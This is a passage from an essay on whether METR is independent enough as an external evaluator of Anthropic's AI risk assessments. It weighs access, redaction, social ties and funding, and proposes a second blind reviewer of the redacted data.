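The terms have since improved. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish its results. Akinai (2026), writing for the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun, reported that the team had six members and that Anthropic couldn't veto publication of the team's risk analysis. But the November assessment shows that a company keeps a lot of control if it can still redact the evidence.

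Anthropic says independent evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued that METR isn't really independent. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges pointed out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would generally have to step aside. He also thought that METR had too few staff and that Anthropic could take away any authority it had.

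Payment is a weaker reason than access to doubt METR's independence from Anthropic. METR took no payment for the November assessment, and announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. But it can't do this work without access, which Anthropic controls. METR's reviews contain plenty of criticism, which suggests it doesn't simply approve whatever Anthropic writes. But its May, October and November reviews all accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was low or very low. That could be because the risk really was low, or because METR felt free to criticise Anthropic's arguments but not to reject its conclusion. Outsiders would need to see the underlying evidence to know which.

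Public readers don't need an invitation, and they may have expertise that neither the company nor its reviewer thought to look for, as McGuire and colleagues did when they rebuilt GiveWell's deworming model. They can find a weak step in an argument or an unsupported number, but they can't discover that "less than two" means 1.97, or that the most telling examples are missing. A confidential reviewer can discover both, but then readers have to trust the reviewer.

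A second reviewer could reduce how much readers have to take on trust. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators. One of them, or a group with fewer ties to the company, could analyse the same redacted data without seeing METR's answer and publish only its own estimate of the speed-up. This resembles the forum proposal for confidential reviewers of Open Philanthropy's grants, but adds a check on the reviewer. If the second estimate were also close to two, readers would have better grounds for believing METR, and Anthropic wouldn't have to reveal anything more to its competitors.
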